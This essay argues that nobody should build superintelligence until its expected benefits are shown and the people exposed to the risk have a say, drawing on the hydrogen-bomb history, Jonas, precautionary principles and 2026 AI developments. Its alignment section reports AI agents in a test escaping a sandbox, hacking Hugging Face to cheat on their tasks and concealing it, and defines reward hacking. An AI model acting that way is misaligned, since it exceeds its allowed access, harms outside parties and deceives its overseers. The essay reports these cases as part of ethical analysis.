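# The ethical case for restraint in building superintelligence

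## The restraint argument and the terms it uses

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. No such system exists, but several companies are working towards one, and researchers, politicians and some of the companies' executives disagree about whether anyone should build it. Defenders of the restraint argument hold that nobody should build superintelligence merely because they can, and that nobody should build it until someone has shown that its expected benefits outweigh its expected harms.

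Written out as premises, the argument runs as follows.

(1) Being able to build a technology is not in itself a reason to build it.

(2) If a technology could do grave and irreversible harm to everyone, people may build it only after they have shown that it can be expected to do good and have given those exposed to the harm a say in the decision.

(3) Nobody has yet shown this for superintelligence.

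(4) Holding back is possible.

(5) The conduct of rivals does not remove the duty to hold back.

Therefore nobody ought to build superintelligence until the conditions in (2) hold.

Premises (2) and (3) alone imply the conclusion. The other premises address excuses that people still make after accepting both: that anything within reach is worth having, that nobody could stop superintelligence from being built anyway, or that a less careful rival would build it first. An opponent can therefore reject the moral rule, dispute the facts, or defend one of the excuses, and each objection depends on different evidence.

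The expected good of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If superintelligence brings a gain of size G unless it ends in catastrophe, and the catastrophe has probability p and brings a loss of size L, then the expected good of building it is (1 − p)G − pL. This is above zero only if G is greater than L × p/(1 − p). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a treaty proposal from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that many people put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. With p at 0.1, the gain has to exceed one ninth of the loss. It could easily do so if the loss is a recession, but it may not if the loss is everyone alive and everyone who would have lived after them. Two people who agree on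 the 10% can therefore still disagree about the result. The sum also leaves out the option of building later, which may be better than building now.

Premise (2) also requires that someone show the favourable sum to others and that the people who would bear the risk have a say. A company that did the arithmetic correctly but in private would meet neither requirement.

Premise (2) concerns harm that nobody could undo, so most technologies, and most uses of AI, fall outside it. Scher and colleagues list many dangers of AI that humanity could probably survive, including economic upheaval, new biological weapons and mass surveillance. They distinguish these from the danger that AI systems become capable enough to disempower humanity permanently, which is the kind of harm the premise covers.

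Premise (3) describes the evidence at a particular time, so it could become false, and the conclusion would then no longer follow. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence similarly calls for a prohibition that lasts until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejects the conclusion on several grounds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". By calling it infeasible, he denies (4). His belief that companies can build AI safely, with great benefits, bears on (3), and his insistence that authoritarian states must not build AI first bears on (5). But he is writing about AI development in general, so a reader could accept all of these claims for today's AI and still ask whether they hold for superintelligence.

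### The terms

No technical test determines when a system becomes superintelligent, and definitions differ, so a company could build one without anyone agreeing that it had. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, defines superintelligence as AI "that surpasses human intelligence in every way", according to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*. By that definition, a system slightly better than the best person at everything would qualify. Scher and colleagues would exclude it because they require AI to be substantially smarter than humans. Both definitions require more than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which performs at roughly human level across all cognitive domains.

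Superintelligence differs from existing superhuman programs in its breadth. A chess program can beat every grandmaster and do nothing else. A harder case arose on November 21, 2026, when a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of the company's AI model, Claude. Mathematicians were still checking the claim when Raj (2026) wrote *Superintelligence is arriving*. If the proof holds, it will be evidence of extraordinary ability in mathematics, but a superintelligence would also far surpass the best chip designers, trial lawyers and military planners.

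Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time, and the companies that train them. The leading model changes often. In late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, passing Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Any rule written for "frontier AI" will therefore apply to different systems from one year to the next.

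Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its developers and users intend. It is difficult because nobody writes the goals into the program. Training adjusts hundreds of billions or trillions of numerical weights until the system performs well. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can then set a goal by changing the weights by hand, or explain with certainty why the system made a particular choice. One well-known failure is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut its developers did not intend.

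A far more serious failure came in the summer of 2026, during a test at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. A swarm of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke out of a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Martin writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the agents did this to cheat on their assigned tasks and concealed it. The agents were at least partly able to do what their developers wanted, but they used that ability for something else.

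Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors, with decreasing human involvement. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes a loop in which a company hands much of its coding and experimenting to its current model, so the next model arrives sooner. That model does a larger share of the work, and the one after it arrives sooner still. Each round leaves less time to check that a model is safe before it starts helping to build its successor. Anthropic's use of Claude to help develop later versions of Claude is an early and partial example. In the full version, Claude would design and train its successor without any researcher taking part. Outlook India notes that this has not happened and is not inevitable. If it did happen, Scher and colleagues think the loop might lead to substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. That would leave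 very little time to meet the conditions in premise (2).

### Where AI stands in late 2026

Meta has named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs, and the division's head, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that superintelligence "is arriving", according to News' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026). OpenAI is more guarded. Its proposal *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but also calls for limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) attributes the proposal to the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as covered in Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). In November, after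 about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Rodriguez gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times, with about 80% of the speed-up due to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

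These estimates cover only the speed of progress, so a company could be progressing twice as fast and still be some way from its goal. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers told it of "signs of life". The doubling may hold only for tasks with clear instructions and easily measured results. But METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and it saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would take effect within a year.

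Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI assistance doubles the pace of AI progress. In its August risk report, the company said its models had not reached it. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. It based this determination on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models, according to the filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. The two statements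 are compatible because the one to investors was about where the research is heading, not about a single model.

Outsiders can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the details would give rivals a road map. That worry seems reasonable, but it creates a difficulty for anyone who hopes to satisfy premise (2), because the evidence needed to show the public that the next step is safe may itself be unsafe to publish.

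### Four meanings of restraint

Some people who call for restraint may want superintelligence never to be built. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, called on Congress in November to "ban artificial superintelligence", and in the remarks quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* she gave no condition for lifting the ban. A permanent ban needs a stronger reason than a lack of evidence about safety, because that evidence could arrive later. One possible reason is that people might be unable to control a superintelligence. OpenAI concedes in its own proposal that this might be true even of a perfectly aligned system, if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Someone who thought every superintelligence would be beyond human control, and who valued that control above anything superintelligence could offer, would have grounds for never building one.

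The restraint argument has a weaker conclusion, that superintelligence should not be built until certain conditions hold. A moratorium is a halt, agreed or imposed, that lasts until then. Scher and colleagues propose one led by the United States and China, and they expect it might last decades. They say it would mean forgoing useful AI capabilities and would open some new routes to authoritarian control. They describe their aim as postponement, so someone can support their proposed treaty and still look forward to superintelligence.

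Others want companies to slow gains in AI capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. This is called pacing. Amodei argued for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) because he thinks building too fast is reckless, while not building deprives humanity of benefits or leaves AI to authoritarian powers. Anthropic has since adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, and the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. He compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who needs to stop the car, not just slow down.

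Restraint can also mean building other kinds of AI instead, such as narrow systems for specific functions, or finding further uses for existing models. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would preserve access to current AI applications while halting the advance towards superintelligence. This sort of restraint need not be slow. A government could spend heavily on AI for drug discovery and forbid work on more capable general systems in the same budget.

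Someone can accept one of these without accepting the rest. Amodei accepts pacing and rejects a halt, although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Häggström wants a halt and sees little value in the pacing proposed so far. A defender of the restraint argument could support pacing to gain time to meet the conditions in (2), but would have to object if pacing still led to superintelligence before anyone had met them.

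Public statements often leave the kind of restraint unclear. OpenAI writes that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, which is a conditional position rather than a call for a permanent ban. Wang, in the post that Common Dreams quotes, wants the whole industry to leave its "default path" and build technology that gives all humans greater agency. That could mean a slower version of what Meta is already building, or a different kind of AI altogether.

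## The technological imperative: from "can" to "ought"

Premise (1) of the restraint argument is that being able to build a technology is not in itself a reason to build it. Few people deny this outright, but many talk as though it were false. They are relying on what is usually called the technological imperative. People use the phrase for three claims. The first is a prediction that somebody will build whatever people can build. The second is a norm that people ought to build whatever they can. The third is about motive, that scientists and engineers feel drawn to problems they can see how to solve.

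Edward Teller, the physicist who pressed hardest for the hydrogen bomb, wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that if the bomb was possible, it was "out of our powers to prevent it", and people could only delay it by some years (quoted in Galison and Bernstein's *In any light*). Alexandr Wang makes a similar prediction when he says that superintelligence "is arriving". OpenAI, whatever its reasons, is stating a norm rather than a prediction when it calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

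None of these claims implies the others. Someone can find a problem irresistible and still think it wrong to solve it. Even if somebody will build superintelligence anyway, that does not by itself show that anyone ought to, just as being confident that there will be murders next year is not a reason to commit one.

### Ellul, Winner and the demands of technology

Jacques Ellul, a French social theorist, defended a sweeping version of the prediction. He wrote about "technique", which for him included machines and efficient methods of every kind. *Autonomous Technology* (Winner, 1977) reconstructs his argument that technique grows by itself once three conditions hold: people everywhere are willing to seek out and use innovations, every technical field has an organised social system, and existing techniques supply the material for new combinations. In this account, each invention becomes virtually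 inevitable at a certain time, and it hardly matters who makes it.

Ellul made this claim only about technique as a whole. He allowed that barriers may stop the progress of any single technique, so even if he was right, his claim does not imply that superintelligence will arrive. His first condition also depends on what people want, which could change. Ellul was one of technology's harshest critics, and he was not urging anyone to take part in its advance. Winner thinks Ellul got several things wrong, including the difference between what happens in a laboratory and what happens when people put a discovery to use. A society could permit the laboratory work but refuse to use what it discovers.

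Winner uses "technological imperative" in another sense. If people want something and have chosen a technology to get it, they must also supply whatever that technology needs to work. Cars need fuel, repair shops and highways. Donor hearts became scarce only once surgeons learned to transplant them.

This "must" is conditional, and it applies only after the choice. But Winner thinks people tend to forget the condition. In a society that runs on electricity, building enough power plants comes to seem a moral duty, and anyone who objects seems malicious, stupid or mad. People also cannot always know in advance what a technology will require of them, so they may end up making enormous investments they would have liked to avoid.

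If a government ran its hospitals and tax offices on superintelligent systems, its officials might be right that they had to keep the systems running. That need would have no bearing on whether anyone should have built the systems, but it is a reason to ask that question before governments depend on them.

### "Technically sweet"

The most famous statement of the motive comes from J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission held a hearing on whether he was a security risk, and part of the case against him was his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. On April 13 he testified that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". He added that you argue about what to do with it only after you have had your technical success, and that this was how it had been with the atomic bomb.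 The remark is in Polenberg's edition of the transcript, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2002).

Oppenheimer said this at the hearing to explain why he would probably have given different advice in 1949 if he had known what he knew by 1951, though the line sounds like a creed when quoted alone. In October 1949 he chaired the committee of scientists that advised the commission, and the members present agreed that the United States should not begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Their report gave an "imaginative and concerted attack" on the problem a better than even chance of success, but Oppenheimer told the hearing that the objection was "that we did not like the weapon". In a separate statement, Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light".

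President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead anyway in January 1950. The plan at the time looked worse and worse as physicists did the calculations, but by 1951 they had a much better one. Oppenheimer said in his 1954 security hearing that the new plan was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". Once he saw how to make the bomb, it was clear to him that one had to at least make it. He thought the only remaining problem was the military, political and humane one of what to do with it afterwards.

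This testimony supports two readings, and both may be true. The first is that the design's elegance distracted Oppenheimer from the moral question. The second is that he took the design as evidence about the Soviet Union. If American physicists could now see how to build the bomb, Soviet physicists probably could too, and Oppenheimer did say that with this insight his committee would have thought it "almost hopeless" to keep the weapon out of enemy hands. On the second reading, getting from "can" to "ought" requires a further belief that the United States must not lack a weapon its enemy has.

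Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told the hearing that he paid little attention to the moral implications of the atomic bomb until the work was done or nearly done. He gave the war as the reason, so technical attraction cannot fully explain his behavior. But the technical work still came first and the moral questions later, as Oppenheimer had described.

If the motive is this strong, it is a reason to be careful about who decides. People absorbed in a problem are likely to put off asking whether to solve it until they already have. They may still be right about the benefits, but this tendency suggests that people who do not feel the attraction should have a part in the decision, which premise (2) requires on other grounds.

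### The missing premise

Premise (1) denies this norm. The planner Hasan Ozbekhan attacked it in *The Triumph of Technology: "Can" Implies "Ought"* (System Development Corporation, 1967). The subtitle reverses the familiar ethical principle that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. Ozbekhan proposed that planners should first establish what is worth achieving and then assess what is feasible in that light. He thought this would free policy from what he called expediency. Planners who begin with feasibility are apt to adopt a goal because they have the means to reach it.

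Anyone who is able to build something is also able not to build it. If ability alone were a reason to act, they would have as much reason to refrain as to go ahead. The norm therefore fails, and the choice has to depend on something besides ability.

In *Towards a Technoethics*, the philosopher Mario Bunge shows that an engineer's recommendation depends on a value judgment. It has this basic form: if A produces B, and you value B, do A. If a means M produces a goal G along with side effects S, the person deciding must value G and S together, since they cannot have one without the other. And if another act C produces D, they should do A only if they prefer B to D.

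So technology can make an action seem compulsory, but only to people who already have certain aims. Those who feel that technology rules us are right about this pressure. But as those who think we direct it freely recognize, we can still decline by giving up the aim or deciding that something else matters more.

The hydrogen bomb fits this form closely. With its missing premises put back, the argument for building it in 1949 would have been:

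(a) The United States can probably build a hydrogen bomb.

(b) Building one would make the country safer than any alternative would, after counting the side effects.

(c) The country ought to do what makes it safest.

Therefore the United States ought to build a hydrogen bomb.

Oppenheimer's committee could accept (a) and still reject the conclusion, because it disputed (b). He told the hearing that the members thought a thermonuclear arms race would be bad for the United States even if it got the bomb a couple of years early, since the United States was far more vulnerable to such weapons than the Soviet Union and far less likely to use them first. The majority hoped that declining to build the bomb might set an example that limited "the totality of war". Their alternative was to make more atomic weapons, of better and more varied kinds. Supporters of the bomb, such as the physicist Ernest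 Lawrence, believed that the Soviet Union would soon build one and that America had better be first. Fermi and Rabi went further than the majority and also objected to (c), calling it wrong on fundamental ethical principles to start developing such a weapon. None of these disagreements was about whether the bomb would work.

The same argument for superintelligence has less support at each step. Nobody yet knows whether companies can build it. The benefits might be cures for diseases and an end to poverty, but the side effects include some chance that humanity permanently loses control of its future. Building superintelligence soon also has to be compared with building it later and with using narrower AI, which might deliver many of the cures. Most of the disagreement is about these questions, which "We will soon be able to build it, so we must" leaves out.

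Most discussion of the ethics of artificial general intelligence is about alignment. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) objects that this focus assumes an answer to the prior question of whether anyone should build it at all. Building it, Klotz writes, "requires justification that goes beyond 'we can, therefore we should.'" Klotz thinks people usually get from "can" to "should" by assuming that general intelligence is extraordinarily valuable, and that they hardly ever examine this assumption.

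Klotz tests the technological imperative against evolution. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and already faces nuclear war and engineered pandemics, both dangers of its own making. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without anything like general intelligence. Perhaps general intelligence tends to endanger whatever species has it, in which case even a perfectly aligned AI would inherit the problem.

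This evidence seems weak. Horseshoe crabs are a rare success among a vast number of unintelligent species, most of which died out, and a single generally intelligent species is too small a sample to reveal a tendency. People who want general AI mostly want it for medicine and science, and the lifespan of a species is a poor measure of either. Klotz concedes that intelligence may have value apart from survival, and considers the most compelling objection to be that intelligence could prevent extinctions, for instance by deflecting an asteroid. But the logical point doesn't depend on the evidence about species. Anyone who wants to build general AI because intelligence is valuable still has to show that this much intelligence, in this form, would be valuable. Klotz concludes only that proponents should have to show that the risks are manageable, not that governments should prohibit general AI.

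### The Catholic formulation

The Catholic Church teaches that "can" does not imply "ought". *Donum vitae*, the Vatican's 1987 instruction on reproductive medicine, holds that something is not morally admissible just because it is technically possible. *Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican's 2025 note on AI, likewise considers the ends and means of an application and does not treat feasibility as enough.

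Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject in May 2026 in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. According to the summary published with *Encyclical Letter Magnifica Humanitas of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he regards technology as not "inherently evil" but never neutral, because it takes on the characteristics of the people who devise, finance, regulate and use it. As quoted in BizNewsAsia's *Magnifica Humanitas Encyclical on Human Intelligence* (2026), he warns against making technology "the standard by which everything is judged", because it then determines what people value and what they discard. Ozbekhan had much the same worry about planning. Leo also wants to "disarm AI". Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026) explains that this means removing AI from military and economic interests, regulating AI companies more strictly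 and inviting broad participation in shaping the technology.

A reader does not have to be Catholic to accept the 1987 formulation, because it only rejects an inference. The Church's specific prohibitions, however, depend on its own view of the human person. *Donum vitae* condemned in vitro fertilisation, which many people who accept the same principle consider a great good. Agreement on premise (1) therefore settles very little about which technologies to build.

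### Knowledge, free inquiry and options

An opponent of restraint can give up "can implies ought" and make a weaker claim. Perhaps being able to build something gives people some reason to build it, or creates a presumption in favor of building it that only a serious harm can defeat. The weaker claim is much more plausible and has several arguments in its favor.

One argument for moving from "can" to "ought" is that knowledge is good in itself. Bunge thinks this makes pure science good or at worst indifferent. He does not say the same of technology, because it gives power over things and people, "and not all power is good to everyone". If knowledge is good in itself, there is some value in finding out whether superintelligence is possible, even for people who hope it is not.

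Bethe was in this position over the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 he turned down Teller's invitation to work on it, but he began in the summer of 1950, after the Korean War broke out. In the passage reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, he says he mainly hoped to prove such a bomb impossible, which he thought would have been the greatest security the United States could have. Only research could have provided that proof, so his case is a very strong argument for open inquiry. But the bomb turned out to be possible, and Bethe spent eight months of 1952 at Los Alamos helping to prepare the first full-scale test. He told the hearing that he still felt he might have done the wrong thing.

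His case also shows how hard it can be to separate research from building. Oppenheimer's committee had warned that nobody could be sure of the weapon without building and testing it. Similarly, developers often discover what a large AI model can do only after they have trained it. If the value of knowledge justifies research, it also gives some support to building when that is the only conclusive experiment, though this support has to be weighed against the experiment's danger. The argument is strongest for theoretical work and the study of existing models, where there is still a great deal to learn at much lower risk.

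The argument from freedom of inquiry is different because it rests on people's rights, so it would hold even if a particular piece of knowledge were worthless. Researchers should be able to pursue a question without asking permission. Authorities who decide in advance which truths are too dangerous will often be mistaken, and sometimes they will be protecting themselves. This is a good reason to leave people free to theorise, argue and publish, with exceptions only for unusually dangerous details. The argument weakens as research begins to affect people who never agreed to take part, and a chemist's freedom to study a poison gas does not include releasing it in a railway station.

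Winner discusses the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who thought that modern scientists observe the world but also start processes in it whose outcome nobody can predict. Training a superintelligence would be research of this kind. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test, so somebody else's experiment harmed an outside company. Ian Barbour, who wrote on science and religion, argues in the Gifford Lectures' *Views of Technology* that the most important form of freedom is participation in the decisions that affect our lives. If he is right, researchers' freedom to pursue their work does not automatically outweigh other people's freedom to take part in decisions that affect them.

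This argument is weakest as a case for releasing a model, though it still offers some support. Outside researchers can study a model much more easily when they have access to it, but a company could give them access without selling the model to millions of customers.

The argument from options seems the strongest. A new capability lets people do things they could not do before, and they may still choose not to. Barbour cites birth control, which allows couples to choose the size and timing of their families. Winner observes that technology always does more than its makers intended, and that a world where inventions did only what people planned would be "radically constricted". A capability could therefore be worth developing before anyone knows what it is for.

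Barbour also reports a more urgent version from the engineer Samuel Florman, who writes that "we have no choice but to press ahead" while there are people to feed and diseases to conquer. Florman says that turning our backs on technological change would express satisfaction with present hunger and disease. This supplies the missing premise, and it is a good one. But it supports technological change in general, so a society could accept it and still refuse one technology, putting the money into vaccines instead.

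The argument from options depends on being able to leave the option unused. Suppose a new technology is equally likely to be worth 10 or −30 if used, and its owners will learn which before they decide whether to use it. If they are free to decline, they gain 10 half of the time and nothing otherwise, so having the technology is worth 5 on average. If they will use it regardless, having it is worth −10 on average. If q is the probability that they will use it regardless, having it is worth 5(1 − q) − 10q = 5 − 15q, which is positive only if q is less than one third.

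Oppenheimer came to think that the hydrogen bomb, if built, was likely to be used. Gordon Gray, who chaired his security hearing, asked when his moral convictions about the weapon had become strong. Oppenheimer said it was when he realised that the United States would tend to use any weapon it had. Gray then asked whether he sharply distinguished between developing a weapon and committing oneself to use it. Oppenheimer said there was a distinction, "but in fact we have not made it". So far he has been too pessimistic, since no country has used a hydrogen bomb in war.

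The argument may fit superintelligence less well than it fit the bomb. A bomb does nothing in storage, and physicists could test one on a remote Pacific island. The owners of a superintelligence could also leave it switched off, but they would have to run it to learn whether it was worth 10 or −30. If it could escape their control, the test might cause the harm they hoped to rule out.

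## Burden of proof and consent when a harm could be final

If people can learn whether a superintelligence is safe only by running one, somebody has to decide beforehand how much evidence would justify running it. Premise (2) places the burden of supplying that evidence, the burden of proof, on those who want to build, and gives those exposed to the harm a say. Most technologies, including the telephone, were introduced without either requirement, so the premise needs a reason for treating some technologies differently.

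### Jonas and the bad forecast

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that earlier moral philosophers could concentrate on acts whose effects were close at hand. Modern technology can alter or end the conditions of life for people not yet born, so Jonas proposed a further duty to act only in ways compatible with the lasting existence of genuine human life. Nobody can reliably predict the long-run effects of a powerful technology, so when forecasts conflict and humanity's existence is at stake, he wanted decision-makers to give the bad forecast priority over the good one.

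One of his reasons was that evolution proceeds by small steps and can absorb mistakes, while technology takes large steps and may leave no time to correct them. Another was that technological projects gather momentum, so people who are free to refuse at the start may be unable to refuse later.

Jonas's main argument is that anyone who acts without knowing the outcome is placing a bet, and part of the stake nearly always belongs to somebody else. He accepted this, since otherwise nobody could act. But he denied that anyone may bet everything other people have in order to make life better, because people can live without the highest good but not with the worst evil. He held that a leader may risk a nation's existence in war if the nation faces destruction anyway, but not to make it richer, and that nobody may ever stake the existence of humanity.

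Jonas's rule is stricter than weighing expected good, which lets a large enough gain outweigh any risk. Under his rule, no gain can justify even a small risk of extinction, so people would have to refuse a cure for every disease if it came with a one-in-a-billion chance of ending humanity. That seems excessive. The rule is more convincing when the risk is substantial and people could get the benefit later or by another route.

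Some developers make an argument that resembles his exception for a nation facing destruction. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the strongest argument he sees for training much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI. He expects agents to be able to break into all but the most secure computer systems. If that danger is coming regardless, building smarter models may be like the leader's desperate war. But the danger comes from the same line of research, so the argument depends on other developers refusing to stop. Pachocki also warns against letting the need for defence become an excuse for recklessness.

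### The precautionary principle

Governments and campaigners have written several versions of a related idea, the precautionary principle, into environmental policy. A weak version appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the UN's 1992 Earth Summit. Under it, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This rules out only one excuse for delay, so a government could comply and still let a company build if it judged that the available measures cost too much.

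In 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and activists wrote a strong version of the precautionary principle at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. They held that people should take precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if cause and effect are not fully established, and that the activity's proponents should bear the burden of proof. Premise (2) is closer to this version, though it covers only grave and irreversible harm to everyone.

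The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including inaction. A regulator who refuses to license a drug protects some patients from side effects and leaves others to die of the disease. A country that gives up nuclear power avoids accidents but may burn more coal. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks, usually the vivid or unfamiliar ones. A ban on superintelligence might likewise prevent discoveries that would have saved lives.

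One reply is to apply the principle only to irreversible catastrophes, and Sunstein himself defended rules of roughly this kind in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007). A society that regrets waiting ten years for superintelligence can still build it, but nobody can recover from extinction. The ordinary losses from waiting would then no longer trigger the principle, so it would not forbid both building and waiting.

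The reply fails if building superintelligence and not building it could both end in catastrophe. For example, a superintelligence might stop an engineered plague that would otherwise kill everyone. People would then have to compare how likely each catastrophe is and ask whether something less dangerous, such as better vaccines or narrower AI, could stop the plague.

The principle also needs a threshold. Otherwise, people could use it to stop any project by telling a frightening story about it. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits it to cases where the bad outcomes are realistic and unacceptable, nobody can assign reliable probabilities, and people care relatively little about the gains they would give up. Superintelligence plausibly meets most of these conditions, but the one about gains is doubtful, because someone with an incurable cancer may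 care more about a possible cure than about anything else.

Developers can sometimes meet a heavy burden of proof. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, some people feared it would create microscopic black holes that could swallow the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth and other bodies for billions of years, at higher energies than the collider would produce, and that those bodies were still there. Nobody can point to a similar natural record for superintelligence.

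### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, puts the burden of proof on those who would restrict a technology. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argues that people should be free to experiment with new technologies by default, unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm. He thinks society can deal with other problems as they arise, and that if lawmakers base policy on worst-case scenarios, the best ones will never happen.

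There are good arguments against requiring inventors to prove that a technology is safe. They cannot prove that it will never cause harm, and early critics of a technology are often wrong about what it will do. Established companies can also afford a long approval process better than newcomers can, so a demand for proof may protect the companies that already dominate. Most importantly, people learn about a technology's dangers by using it. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense for this reason. He compares studying alignment in the models of that time to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, and says that today's models are far more informative.

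Thierer's default depends on society being able to survive its mistakes and correct them. Society can do this with almost every technology he discusses. When it can't, his own exception for serious harm applies, and the dispute is about how compelling the objectors' case has to be.

The burden of proof should depend on the size of the possible loss. To show that a project's expected benefit exceeds its expected harm, builders have to show that the probability of catastrophe is below 10% if the loss would be nine times the gain, and below 0.1% if it would be 999 times the gain. An objector who can establish only a 1% risk has a weak case against the first project but a strong one against the second. Scher and colleagues point out that societies already take strict measures against much smaller risks, such as those in the nuclear industry, which are hundreds of times less likely than a 10%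 chance of extinction and would cause millions of times fewer deaths.

### Risks that nobody agreed to

Even if the expected benefits of building superintelligence outweighed the expected harms, there would still be the question of whether the people who bear the risk consent to it. A surgeon who has correctly calculated that an operation would benefit a patient still has to ask the patient first.

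In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects to treating risk as just another quantity to add up, because the total can be positive even when one person gains and another bears the danger. He starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, so anyone who imposes a risk owes a justification, even if the harm never happens.

The right cannot be absolute. Every driver exposes pedestrians to some risk, and if each pedestrian could veto that risk, any one of them could close the roads. One person could also block a hospital because its ambulances might hit somebody, and the people who needed the hospital would have a complaint too. Hansson proposes that the right gives way when the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, pedestrians also ride in buses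 and ambulances, and traffic law limits what drivers may do to them.

Hansson's test requires more than a hope that the benefits of superintelligence will spread. Companies building it therefore can't meet the test just by arguing that it would work to everyone's advantage because everyone could use its cures. No existing arrangement guarantees a farmer in Malawi a share of those cures, and she imposes no comparable risk on researchers in San Francisco.

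Representation might provide the missing consent, though it works less well for superintelligence than for power stations and chemical plants. Elected governments license those without asking each resident, and residents can vote the government out afterwards. But voters in the United States cannot consent to superintelligence on behalf of people in Kenya, and no later government could reverse an extinction. Legislation in several countries, or a treaty between them, would still be much closer to consent than a decision by a company's board.

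### The Statement on Superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, released a Statement on Superintelligence that closely resembles premise (2). Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and keep control of what they build.

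More than 800 people had signed the call for a prohibition on superintelligence when it was released, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), lists among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the papal adviser Paolo Benanti. The count soon passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, and by mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute put it at 134,015. A signature from a broadcaster or a papal adviser is weak evidence about whether superintelligence is dangerous, but better evidence of what people exposed to the risk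 would accept.

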